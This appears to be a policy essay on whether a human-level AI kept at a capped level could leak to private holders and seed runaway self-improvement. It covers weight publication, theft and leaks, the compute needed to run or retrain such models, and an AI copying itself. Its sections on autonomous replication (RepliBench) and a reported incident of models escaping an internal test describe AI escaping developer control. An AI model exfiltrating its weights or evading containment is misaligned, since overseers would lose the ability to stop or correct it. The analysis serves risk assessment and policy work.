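# Can a Human-Level AI on Private Hardware Be Kept From Seeding Uncontrolled Self-Improvement?

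## The proposal to hold AI at human level, and the objection from a single copy

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do mental work. Many AI systems do a single job, such as playing chess, but researchers have long aimed to build a human-level AI, which could do the intellectual work of a skilled person, including AI research. That last ability might let it raise its own intelligence. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine might someday do this, that the improved machine would see more ways to improve, and that people would soon fall far behind it. He called this the "intelligence explosion". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues argue that it could end in human extinction, because the resulting AIs might have their own uses for the resources people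 need to live.

One proposal for avoiding that outcome is to let AI reach roughly human level and hold it there. People would still get help with medicine, science and office work, which is much of what they want from AI, and nobody would have to control a mind far stronger than their own. The objection is that hackers or private users who got hold of a single copy of a human-level AI could set it to improve itself or build a stronger successor, and that only full transparency and a very effective world government could stop them.

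### Weights, chips and copies

The objection depends on how developers build AI today. In training, a developer runs a program containing billions of adjustable numbers on huge quantities of data and changes the numbers until the output is good. The finished numbers are the model's weights, which a computer stores as an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file can run the model (a process called inference) without the developer's help. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, while others publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download.

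Training and inference both use computing power, or compute. Researchers measure the compute a job needs in operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and a stock of compute in chips. Because chips differ, they often convert a stock into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Training a leading model takes far more chips than the few needed for inference, so a person who could never afford to train one may well be able to run one. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same capability with less compute, lowers these costs over time.

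A holder is a person or group that controls a copy of the AI outside the reach of its developer and regulators. The copy is a seed if the holder uses it to start a chain of ever more capable successors. A seed need not alter its own weights. It could do the ordinary work of an AI researcher and design a better model, which then designs the next. People fear that this chain would end in runaway growth, meaning self-improvement that no one can stop and in which each gain brings the next one sooner.

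### Capped intelligence

The plan to hold AI at human level is called "capped intelligence" in the literature. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in their survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, credit the idea to Bugaj and Goertzel's 2007 paper *Five Ethical Imperatives and their Implications for Human-AGI Interaction*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at or above human level.) The paper is mostly about how to teach ethics to early AGIs, but towards the end it describes three possible futures. In a hard takeoff, an AGI surpasses human understanding in anything from milliseconds to months. In a soft takeoff, it may become as intelligent, but slowly enough for people to keep interacting with it. Under capped intelligence, restrictions in its hardware or software, such as an inability to rewrite its own code, keep the AGI from passing a set level. It would then be one more intelligent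 actor, perhaps somewhat above humans, and Bugaj and Goertzel think ordinary teaching and experience would be enough to make it behave well.

Bugaj and Goertzel's paper does not contain the objection from a single copy or mention hackers, private copies or world government, but two of its remarks come close. The first is that nobody is likely to identify dangerous people and organisations with certainty, let alone deprive them forever of the chance to create an AGI. Bugaj and Goertzel conclude that well-meaning builders should press ahead and set a good example. They do not call for global enforcement. The second remark is that an AGI that cannot modify itself directly might learn programming, discover compilers (the tools that turn written code into a working program), and rewrite its own code as a human developer would. They therefore doubt that the cap would hold, and they also regard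 denying an AGI intellectual growth as a serious wrong. The one firm use they find for a cap is as a test stage, in which a team tries out its ethical training on a limited system before releasing an unlimited one.

In their 2007 paper, Bugaj and Goertzel describe a situation in which *an* AGI cannot pass the limit. In the 2015 survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy, this becomes a situation in which *all* AGIs stay below it. The change matters because one laboratory can cap its own system by design, but a plan to avoid runaway growth by stopping at human level requires every AGI in the world to be capped. Sotala and Yampolskiy make a similar point about safety proposals in general, and complain that people often forget it. They argue that making some AGIs safe is not enough, and that a proposal must also offer a way to make most or nearly all of them safe, or to keep the others from doing considerable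 harm.

### Why a cap seems to need everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, first author on the 2010 paper, had already classified such plans by how many people must cooperate, in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Yudkowsky 2008). A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money to carry out a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most members of a large body, such as a country's voters, to act in a certain way. It takes decades and a good deal of luck, but it can succeed even if a few people refuse. A unanimous strategy fails if even one actor defects, and Yudkowsky considers such strategies impossible in practice. He classifies speeding up a desirable technology as local, slowing a dangerous one as majoritarian, and halting one altogether as usually unanimous.

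A majority is enough only where a single defector cannot do catastrophic damage to the whole world. For most of history, criminals and rebels could do harm, but not on that scale. In his view, whether the same holds for AI depends on what kinds of AI are possible, which no law can change. He compares developing AI to dealing cards from a deck in which one ace stands for a benevolent superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) and another for a hostile one. Dealing out capped AIs does not change the deck. Unless the capped AIs can defeat uncapped ones or prevent anyone from building them, the dealing continues until one of the aces turns up. Yudkowsky (2006) already had the chapter in draft, so this argument against caps is probably older than the term "capped intelligence".

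Suppose that each holder of a copy independently has one chance in a thousand of starting runaway growth. The chance that none of *n* holders does so is then 0.999 to the power *n*, which is about 90 per cent for a hundred holders, 37 per cent for a thousand, and less than 1 per cent for five thousand. The one in a thousand is an invented figure, but with any fixed risk above zero, the chance of avoiding runaway growth falls towards zero as the number of holders grows. This is why a cap seems to require unanimous compliance. Even so, a government that cut the number of holders from five thousand to one hundred would raise the chance of avoiding runaway growth from less than 1 per cent to about 90 per cent, although any one of the hundred could still start it. Unanimity is therefore the right standard if a cap must hold forever, but it is too strict if the cap only has to hold for a few decades.

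Yudkowsky also gives too little weight to the exception he allows. If many capped AIs working for governments and large companies could together find and stop one uncapped AI, a cap would need only majority support.

### The police-state question of 2010

The worry about small private groups appeared in close to its present form in 2010, in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. *What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, whose title uses the forum's slang for sudden runaway growth, considered a world in which hardware or software limits stop self-improvement early, and said that an AI might still become strong enough to take over. As a stopgap, it suggested a "shield AI" that would hunt down any AI growing too powerful too quickly, and would itself have a fixed limit on how much of any resource it could seize. Commenters brought up international regulation and the writer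 David Brin's "transparent society", in which everybody can watch everybody else.

One commenter replied that none of this would stop someone from creating a seed. The commenter reasoned that because the human genome holds only about 770 megabytes, the recipe for a humanlike learning program might be quite short. Given open research in neuroscience and computing, a small team might find such a recipe and run it on a cluster of consumer graphics cards. The commenter estimated that a cluster capable of a thousand trillion operations a second would cost 5 to 20 million dollars, and asked whether anything besides a "worldwide hightech police state" could stop such a team.

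The replies challenged the premises. One reader pointed out that the length of the genome is a poor guide to the computing power a brain needs, because a brain develops through the interaction of genes, environment and the state of the egg, and because estimates based on the activity of neurons are many orders of magnitude higher. The commenter conceded the mistake, but the critic added that the correction would mean a delay of only some 15 to 30 years if computing power kept growing exponentially. Another reader answered that large organisations would get there first, since those with server farms had perhaps five to ten years' advantage in hardware, as well as better funding and more data. He advised making sure that the well-intentioned builders had the most money. That is a local strategy in the sense just described, and it abandons the cap, because the winner of such a race does not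 stop at human level.

The team in this example had to discover how to build a human-level AI. Someone with stolen or published weights can skip that step, because others have already made the discovery and paid for the training. In this respect the modern objection is stronger than the one from 2010, and the poor estimate from the genome doesn't weaken it. The reply about large organisations applies equally to both objections.

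### The objection in five claims

Spelled out in full, the objection runs as follows.

1. A copy of a human-level AI will reach private hands.
2. Private hardware can run it.
3. The copy can improve itself or build a more capable successor.
4. The resulting growth outruns everyone else.
5. Only full transparency, with a world government to enforce it, could stop this.

The argument needs all five. If developers can keep every copy under their control, no one else will have one to misuse. If a copy runs only in a large data centre, the police can look for the building. If a copy can do research but lacks the compute to turn its ideas into a better model, its holder gains a tireless skilled worker, which may be bad enough, but no chain of self-improvement begins. And if a chain does begin but progresses more slowly than the rest of the world can respond, governments face a serious crime but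 have time to deal with it.

The first four claims describe a danger, and the fifth is about the political response it requires. Someone who gives each claim a four in five chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give the whole argument about a one in three chance and the danger alone about two in five. A person can therefore consistently take the threat seriously and reject the world government.

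The third claim has become easier to believe since 2007, now that AI systems do part of the work of AI research under human direction. The fourth is harder to judge. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe two opposing pressures on the pace of growth. Each improvement makes an AI better at finding more, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones take more effort. They expected growth to be fast, partly because plenty of spare hardware might already be available when the software was ready. People still disagree about the pace. The LessWrong post *the problem* recommends that nobody build superintelligence at least until there is scientific consensus that it is safe, and a commenter who rejected that conclusion traced part of the dispute to how fast each side expects AI to take off.

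Yudkowsky and colleagues were writing about the *first* AI with humanlike research ability, which a stolen copy is not. The original developer has the same model and far more chips to run it on, so without a cap, whoever holds the copy ought to lose the race. Under a cap, everyone who obeys stops at human level while the holder keeps going. Stricter compliance by the rest of the world therefore gives a single defector more time to pass the limit.

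On the fifth claim, Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that a restrictive global treaty would be difficult to enforce, since the benefits of AI and the advantage over competitors would tempt countries to break it. They put their effort into designing AIs with reliably benevolent motives and did not conclude that the world needed a stronger government. Others deny that enforcement has to be extreme. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz rejects the claim that ordinary enforcement amounts to a global surveillance state, and notes that many industries are already subject to such rules. He has in mind measures such as American export controls on AI chips. These can work on a holder who needs a room full of specialised chips, but they would do little about one who needs only a gaming computer.

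## How a copy reaches private hardware

A human-level AI could reach private hardware in four ways. The developer could publish the weights. Someone could steal or leak them. The AI could copy itself to a computer the developer does not control. Or a group could train an equivalent model, once better methods had made training cheap enough. Publication is the most ordinary of these, since it requires no crime or accident, and several companies already publish models that are only months behind the best.

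### Published weights

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, its researchers used the index to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose weights stay with the developer. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

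This test is lenient. The researchers counted an open model as having caught up if it outscored the older closed model in at least 5 per cent of re-runs simulated by resampling their data. When they required a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months. They also think the true gap may be larger, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because closed developers do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But it adds that testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and that poor hosting may make the models look worse than they are.

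The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how far open models lag behind closed ones at attacking computer systems. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI tested models on 70 short tasks and a set of simulated networks to break into. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. In a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from only a few networks, and it warns against drawing conclusions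 about other skills.

It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill that AISI had seen, and AISI said it could not predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps. CAISI, AISI's counterpart in the American government, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber attacks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found it ahead of GLM-5.2 but still far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the best open model for cyber, GLM-5.3, six to seven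 months behind.

At the start of December 2026 the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, gives it 337 on an index designed for comparisons over time, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. A closed model had first reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it will keep growing until a better open model appears. The strongest American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that the weights are on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and that anyone can run them independently. French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 in the same week as Kimi's release, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and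 Mistral Match the Frontier*.

The lag varies widely between skills, so a single figure for it can mislead. In the comparison printed in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Kimi K3.1 Pro beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. It loses by 38.1 to 68.1 on the scientific version of that test, and scores less than half as much as Astra on ExploitGym, a hacking test. AI research is the skill that matters most for a seed, and the closest test of it in the comparison is PostTrain Bench, which measures how well an AI can improve another model by further training. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 36.5 there and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 44.6, a gap too small to be reassuring for long.

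If a closed developer reached human level tomorrow and this pattern held, somebody would publish the weights of a comparable model within about a year. But the pattern depends on companies continuing to publish weights, and they often withhold those of their best models. Epoch's table of models lists many open-weight models from Alibaba, but the company offers Qwen3-Max only through its own servers. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 in 2023 but offered Muse Spark in 2026 only as a service. In August 2025 OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141 on Epoch's index, and two days later the closed GPT-5, which scores 150.

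This makes publication the easiest of the four routes for governments to close. A law against publishing human-level weights would have to bind only the few companies able to train such a model, but it would have to bind all of them, in every country, because one release makes the weights available worldwide. Such a law would also meet resistance. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that openness helps people find and repair weaknesses. Hugging Face had just given them an example when it investigated a break-in to its own servers and used open-weight models because the safeguards on closed models blocked some of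 the work.

No later law can recall weights that a company has published. A company that sells access can watch for misuse, ban customers, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. As AISI points out, a company that publishes the weights gives up all of these controls permanently, because users can remove the remaining safeguards and pass copies on. The developer also can't control how many holders there are. A popular model could have five thousand on its first day, a number that in the earlier example left less than a 1 per cent chance of avoiding runaway growth.

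### Theft and leaks

A developer that keeps its weights private has to protect them from theft. In 2024 the American research organisation RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines five security levels by the strongest attacker each should be able to stop. The budgets below are RAND's rough guide to what such an attacker might spend on one operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | People, time and budget |
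|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

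RAND thought that no company could then reach level 5 without years of further work and help from government security agencies.

Developers rarely describe their own security in terms of RAND's levels. When Anthropic strengthened its protections in May 2025, it said they should stop most attackers, including organised criminals, which is close to level 3. It excluded highly capable state attackers and its most sophisticated insiders (staff who already have access to the systems that hold the weights) from that claim. Google DeepMind has tied its safety framework to RAND's levels and recommends level 4 for a future model that could fully automate the work of AI researchers, but this is a target rather than a claim about its present security.

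The objection from a single copy concerns hackers and private users, and level 3 should keep most of them out. But the cap would have to survive a long series of attempts. Suppose that five companies hold human-level weights and that each has a 2 per cent chance of losing them in any year. The chance that none of them does so over twenty years is 0.98 to the power 100, or about 13 per cent. The 2 per cent is invented, and better security would lower it, but even a small yearly risk adds up across five companies and twenty years. Theft by a state would also matter eventually, because criminals or the state's own staff could then steal the weights from it.

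Two well-known leaks began with people the developer had trusted. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, somebody had posted a download link on the message board 4chan, making the model available to anyone. In January 2024, an unknown user put a Mistral model on Hugging Face, and Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. Both models were far below human level. Neither leak required a break-in, so even the strongest security on the company's servers would not have prevented it. Developers who want to keep a human-level model private therefore cannot give the weights to customers or outside researchers, however respectable.

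The size of the file helps the defender a little. According to IT之家, Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 5.6 terabytes in their usual form. Storing each weight less precisely shrinks the file to about 1.4 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The smaller file would take about three hours to send over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit a second. If the developer limited all outgoing traffic from the machines that store the weights to one megabyte a second, the transfer would take 16 days, leaving more time for somebody to notice. Anthropic included an early version of such a limit in its 2025 protections, but it does nothing against an employee who can carry out a drive.

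### An AI that copies itself

In this case the thief is the AI. Researchers call the ability to obtain computing power, copy one's own weights to new servers and keep running when people try to stop it "autonomous replication and adaptation". A human-level AI that did this would have no human holder, and it might seed self-improvement for its own purposes. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that some systems with this ability might spread widely and still be too weak to cause large-scale harm. His concern is with systems strong enough to do so. To show how hard one would be to stop, he cites a RAND study of measures as extreme as disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses or shutting down the internet's infrastructure, and he doubts that even these would be certain to work.

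The best-known test of this ability is RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025. Its 20 families of tasks cover four stages: obtaining money and computing power, getting the weights out, starting a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running for a long time. The strongest of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 families. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to 9. Models could rent cloud servers and copy weights out of a system with simple security, but they had trouble with the identity checks that many providers require and with setting up copies that would last. AISI concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability might soon emerge, particularly if people helped.

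RepliBench measures the four stages separately, but an AI has to get through all of them in a row. If it had an 80 per cent chance at each stage, it would complete all four about 41 per cent of the time. The tests also took place in controlled settings, mostly against weaker defences than a leading developer would use. AISI reported in late 2025 that two models had scored above 60 per cent on its self-replication tests, but it still thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed under real conditions.

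These results are now old, and the underlying skills have improved quickly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models went from completing fewer than 5 per cent of hour-long software tasks in late 2023 to more than 40 per cent, and that in 2025 they began to complete cyber tasks that usually require more than ten years of human experience. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models escaped an internal test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An AI can do this through its tools and network connections without moving its weights, so the incident is evidence about hacking and containment more than about self-copying.

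An AI in a data centre normally has no more access to its own weights than a customer does, so it would have to obtain them much as an outside hacker would. Measures that protect against theft, such as limits on outgoing traffic, therefore also protect against self-copying. But unlike a hacker, the AI is already running inside the developer's network, and staff may give it wide permissions because they rely on it for their own work. A developer that lets a human-level AI manage its servers has in effect hired a large number of insiders, and Anthropic's 2025 claim excluded sophisticated insiders.

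### Training an equivalent model

Even if every developer had perfect security, somebody else could still train a similar model. That is too expensive for private groups today, but algorithmic progress keeps lowering the cost. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. The low end agrees with *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, which compared more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well each predicted text. The study found that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months, or a factor of 2.8 a year.

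Suppose that the first human-level AI takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is Epoch AI's estimate, which it labels speculative, for Grok 4, a model that the company xAI released in July 2025. Suppose also that a private group can afford 10²³ FLOP, which is what Alibaba used in 2023 to train Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model. At 40 per cent of their top speed, a hundred H100 chips would need about a month for that. The cost has to fall by a factor of 5,000. If it falls by a factor of *r* every year, the number of years is log 5,000 divided by log *r*:

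- at 3 times a year, 7.8 years;
- at 6 times a year, 4.8 years;
- at 60 times a year, 2.1 years.

The date depends on the logarithm of the rate, so a twentyfold disagreement about the speed of progress becomes less than a fourfold disagreement about the date. If restrictions on research could hold progress to 1.5 times a year, the same fall would take 21 years. But human-level AIs, which would presumably be in legal use worldwide under a cap, could research better methods themselves and might push the rate above any in the historical record.

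The example assumes that progress will continue at the same rate until the compute needed has fallen by a further factor of 5,000, and nobody knows whether it will. Some improvements may also help large training runs more than small ones, in which case a group with 10²³ FLOP would benefit less than the average suggests. Still, recent models offer some evidence that the compute needed can fall fast. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch's index, while Grok 4, released half a year earlier, scores 147. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 was trained with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 86 times less than Grok 4. This comparison probably overstates the drop, because the Grok figure is speculative, open-weight models may be better tuned to public tests, and Grok 4 may have used more compute than it needed.

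Some of the saving may also come from distillation, in which developers train a new model on the answers of a stronger one. A group can do this without stealing the stronger model's file, by buying access from its owner and collecting enough answers to train on. The result is a weaker model, not a true copy. The Decoder mentions distillation as a possible reason why Kimi K3 lagged in cyber attacks. Under a cap, human-level AIs would be widely sold, so a group trying to rebuild one would have many models to distill from.

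*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, a 2023 paper by Pilz, Heim and Brown, describes two effects of algorithmic progress. Better methods lower the cost of a given capability, so more people can afford it (the access effect). They also let everyone get more out of the compute they already have (the performance effect). Whoever has the most compute gains from this too and usually discovers new capabilities first. In most discussions, the performance effect makes algorithmic progress less alarming, because by the time a small group can train a dangerous model, large developers should have had a better one for years, along with time to study the danger and prepare defences.

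A cap removes most of that protection. Large developers that obey it can use better methods only to run more copies at lower cost, while small groups still get the full benefit of the access effect. For this reason, advocates of a cap tend to want limits on AI research as well as on training. Barnett thinks governments would need some such limits to restrain AI for more than a few months.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

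If human-level weights turned out to be too dangerous, a company could delete its own copies, but it could not at present prove to anyone else that it had deleted them all. Barnett calls the verified deletion of weights an unsolved problem. This is partly because developers train a large model across thousands of chips, keep many instances of it at once, and repeatedly save checkpoints (snapshots of the unfinished weights) in case something goes wrong, so the weights have existed in many places by the time training ends.

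Inspectors would have to account for every copy of the weights. Barnett finds that even tamper-proof logs kept from the first day of training would leave a gap, because an attacker might recover weights from the physical behaviour of the chips without leaving a log entry. The developer could extract a secret copy from its own hardware more easily than any outsider could, and might have good reason to, especially if it suspected that its rivals were doing the same. Surveillance that began after training could not rule out a copy made earlier. If a developer had shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but they could not confirm that nobody in the group had made another copy.

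Barnett's standard is proof that would satisfy a rival state. A cap that depends on each country trusting the others needs this proof, and no country can now provide it. A weaker standard may be enough for other purposes. A government that deleted 99 of every 100 copies would greatly reduce the number of holders, and a forgotten checkpoint harms nobody until somebody finds it and has the hardware to run it.

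Barnett concludes that governments should stop developers from training such models. Under his plan, people could keep using existing AI systems, which he considers safe enough. The limits would fall on training, which is easier to monitor because it takes far more chips. He would consider even a model that could do most of the work of AI research too dangerous to create. The proposal to let AI reach human level and hold it there would allow developers to create such a model. Its weights would be the ones that thieves, careless customers and rival governments would most want to copy, and they would have to be tracked for as long as the cap lasted. A cap somewhat below human level would give up some of the benefits, but a leaked copy would be much less useful as a seed.

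## The hardware a private copy needs, and how its holder could get more

Someone who obtains the weights of a human-level AI still needs a machine that can run them. The size of the machine depends mainly on the number of weights, which nobody knows because the AI does not exist yet. The best guide is the largest open-weight models of 2026, which have between one and three trillion weights. A single server that costs about as much as a modest house can run the smaller ones.

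### How much memory the weights fill

A chip works quickly only on numbers already in its own memory, so a model needs roughly as much memory as its number of weights times the bytes per weight. Developers have traditionally stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, but anyone can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, usually with a small loss of quality.

Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists that open-weight model at 1.05 trillion weights. At 8 bits (one byte) per weight, the model takes up 1,050 gigabytes. At 4 bits, each weight would take half a byte, but the file must also store extra numbers to reverse the rounding, so Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per weight, which gives 567 gigabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory.

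| Bits per weight | Memory for the weights | 80-gigabyte chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,100 GB | 27 |
| 8 | 1,050 GB | 14 |
| 4 | 567 GB | 8 |

Manufacturers usually sell these chips in servers of eight, so the 4-bit version fits in one server and the 8-bit version needs two. Published requirements match the formula. ThakiCloud's *Kimi K2.6*, a cloud company's guide to another trillion-weight model, calls for about eight H100s at 4 bits. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512* lists one H100 server as enough to run an older Mistral model with 675 billion weights at 4 bits. At 8 bits, that model needs a server whose chips have more memory, because eight H100s hold only 640 gigabytes.

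The strongest open-weight models are larger. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, and Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, says the model needs about 1.56 terabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight. That much memory requires 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, or three servers.

In recent years, a new server with eight H100s has cost roughly $300,000, though prices fluctuate considerably. A small company, a criminal gang or a wealthy enthusiast could afford one. Nvidia rates its own version at up to 10.2 kilowatts, about what a home charger for an electric car draws. Running constantly at that power, the server would use about 89,000 kilowatt-hours a year, as much as eight American homes.

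### How much work one server can do

Models of this kind use only some of their weights for each token (a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word). Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion of them per token, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6*. The server has to hold all trillion in memory, but it does only as much arithmetic per token as a much smaller model would need. A machine big enough to hold the model therefore has computing power to spare, which it can use to run many conversations or tasks at once.

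The research firm SemiAnalysis measures this number in *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T — H200 vs MI325X*. Each Nvidia H200 chip handles 961 tokens a second while every user receives 31. The H200 has the same computing power as the H100 but more memory. The calculation for a server of eight H200s follows.

1. The eight chips together handle about 7,700 tokens a second.
2. The standard test gives the model about 8,000 tokens to read for every 1,000 it writes. If the 961 counts both, as it appears to, one token in nine is output, or about 854 a second.
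3. At 31 tokens a second each, that is enough for about 28 copies of the AI working at the same time.

SemiAnalysis reports 2,078 tokens a second for the newer B200 chip, at a slightly higher speed per user, and the same calculation gives 54 copies. A server of H100s would run fewer than 28, because the weights leave only about 70 gigabytes of its memory for everything else, and each copy needs some of that to keep track of the text it has read. Long tasks need more of this working memory, which reduces the number further.

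The number of human workers the server could match depends on how many tokens a human-level AI needs for an hour's worth of skilled work, which nobody has established. The server generates about 3.1 million tokens an hour. A person thinking aloud without pause, at 150 words a minute, would produce about 12,000 tokens an hour. If the AI needed only that many, the server would do the work of 256 people at any moment. If it needed 100,000, roughly what one copy generates in an hour, the server would do the work of 31 people, and if it needed a million, the work of three. Because the server runs 168 hours a week and an employee works 40, these figures correspond to about 1,100, 130 and 13 full-time workers.

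Even the highest figure is small compared with what a developer has. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) estimated in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI already had enough chips for tens of millions of digital workers, though only for a narrow set of tasks. A private holder starts with something like a research department, while large companies each have the equivalent of a country's workforce.

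### How soon a gaming computer is enough

A server is still more conspicuous than a gaming computer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models that fit on a single consumer graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, lag the best models of any size by 6 to 12 months. Epoch priced that card at under $2,500. The average lag was 6.3 months on a general index of ability, a little over 7 months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The small models were also improving faster there, by 125 points a year against 80 for the leaders.

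Epoch's data end in August 2025, and its tests are mostly short-answer questions. Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. Long tasks also need more memory. Epoch calculates that the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes of memory are enough for about 40 billion weights if the model keeps track of 8,000 tokens. With 20,000 tokens, a length that reasoning models often reach, the working memory more than doubles and leaves room for only about 25 billion weights.

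A more recent forecast, from a talk by Ahmad Osman that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, implies a longer wait. Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single RTX 5090 would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, and he called this conservative. In June 2026, GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber attacks, so if he is right, a consumer card would trail the frontier by about two years in that skill. This is one speaker's guess, but it concerns a model that can carry out long tasks, which matter more for a seed than answering exam questions.

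Both figures describe new, smaller models that match an old large one, so they do not mean that a stolen file of a trillion weights will ever fit on a gaming card. A holder can keep most of such a file in a computer's ordinary memory and feed it to the card in pieces, but Epoch notes that this is much slower. To fit human-level AI on the card, somebody would first have to train a small model that capable. Under a cap, legitimate companies would have strong reasons to do so, since a smaller model is cheaper to run and their customers could use it on their own computers. The cap would also stay fixed while consumer hardware improved, so that hardware would eventually be able to run a model at the capped level. A cap that relies on human-level AI needing a server can probably do so for only a few years.

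### Why hard problems need more than a running copy

A machine that can run a model may still be too small to get the model's best work. On hard problems an AI may have to try many approaches, most of which fail, and each attempt uses inference. Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test gives an idea of how much inference such problems take. In 2026 the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős, each hard and interesting enough that a solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. The AI has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof.

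Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models that each had one attempt at each of 68 problems, with $300 of inference and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and its total rose to five.

Each successful attempt cost between $47 and $1,384, less than a mathematician earns in a week or two. But all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 for each problem solved, because nobody could tell in advance which would succeed. Astra disproved one statement in all six of its attempts, but solved two other problems in only one in three attempts. It made another 172 attempts on problems it never solved.

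For a rough estimate, suppose a holder's one server ran Mistral Large 4 as fast as SemiAnalysis' chips ran Kimi. In an hour it would read 24.6 million tokens and write 3.1 million, which would sell for about $24 at Mistral AI's list prices. If a dollar buys as much computing from OpenAI as from Mistral, a $300 attempt would take the whole server about 13 hours, and Epoch's $220,000 would take it about 13 months. A developer with ten thousand such servers could do those 13 months of work in an hour, if it ran the attempts in parallel and none took longer than that.

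The test may overstate the effort needed to find a good idea, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more effort than finding it. When an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems, the ordinary proof ran to 18 pages and the Lean version to 1.2 million lines. On the other hand, testing an idea takes more computation in AI research than in mathematics, because an idea for a better model needs training experiments, while a computer can check a proof with little computation.

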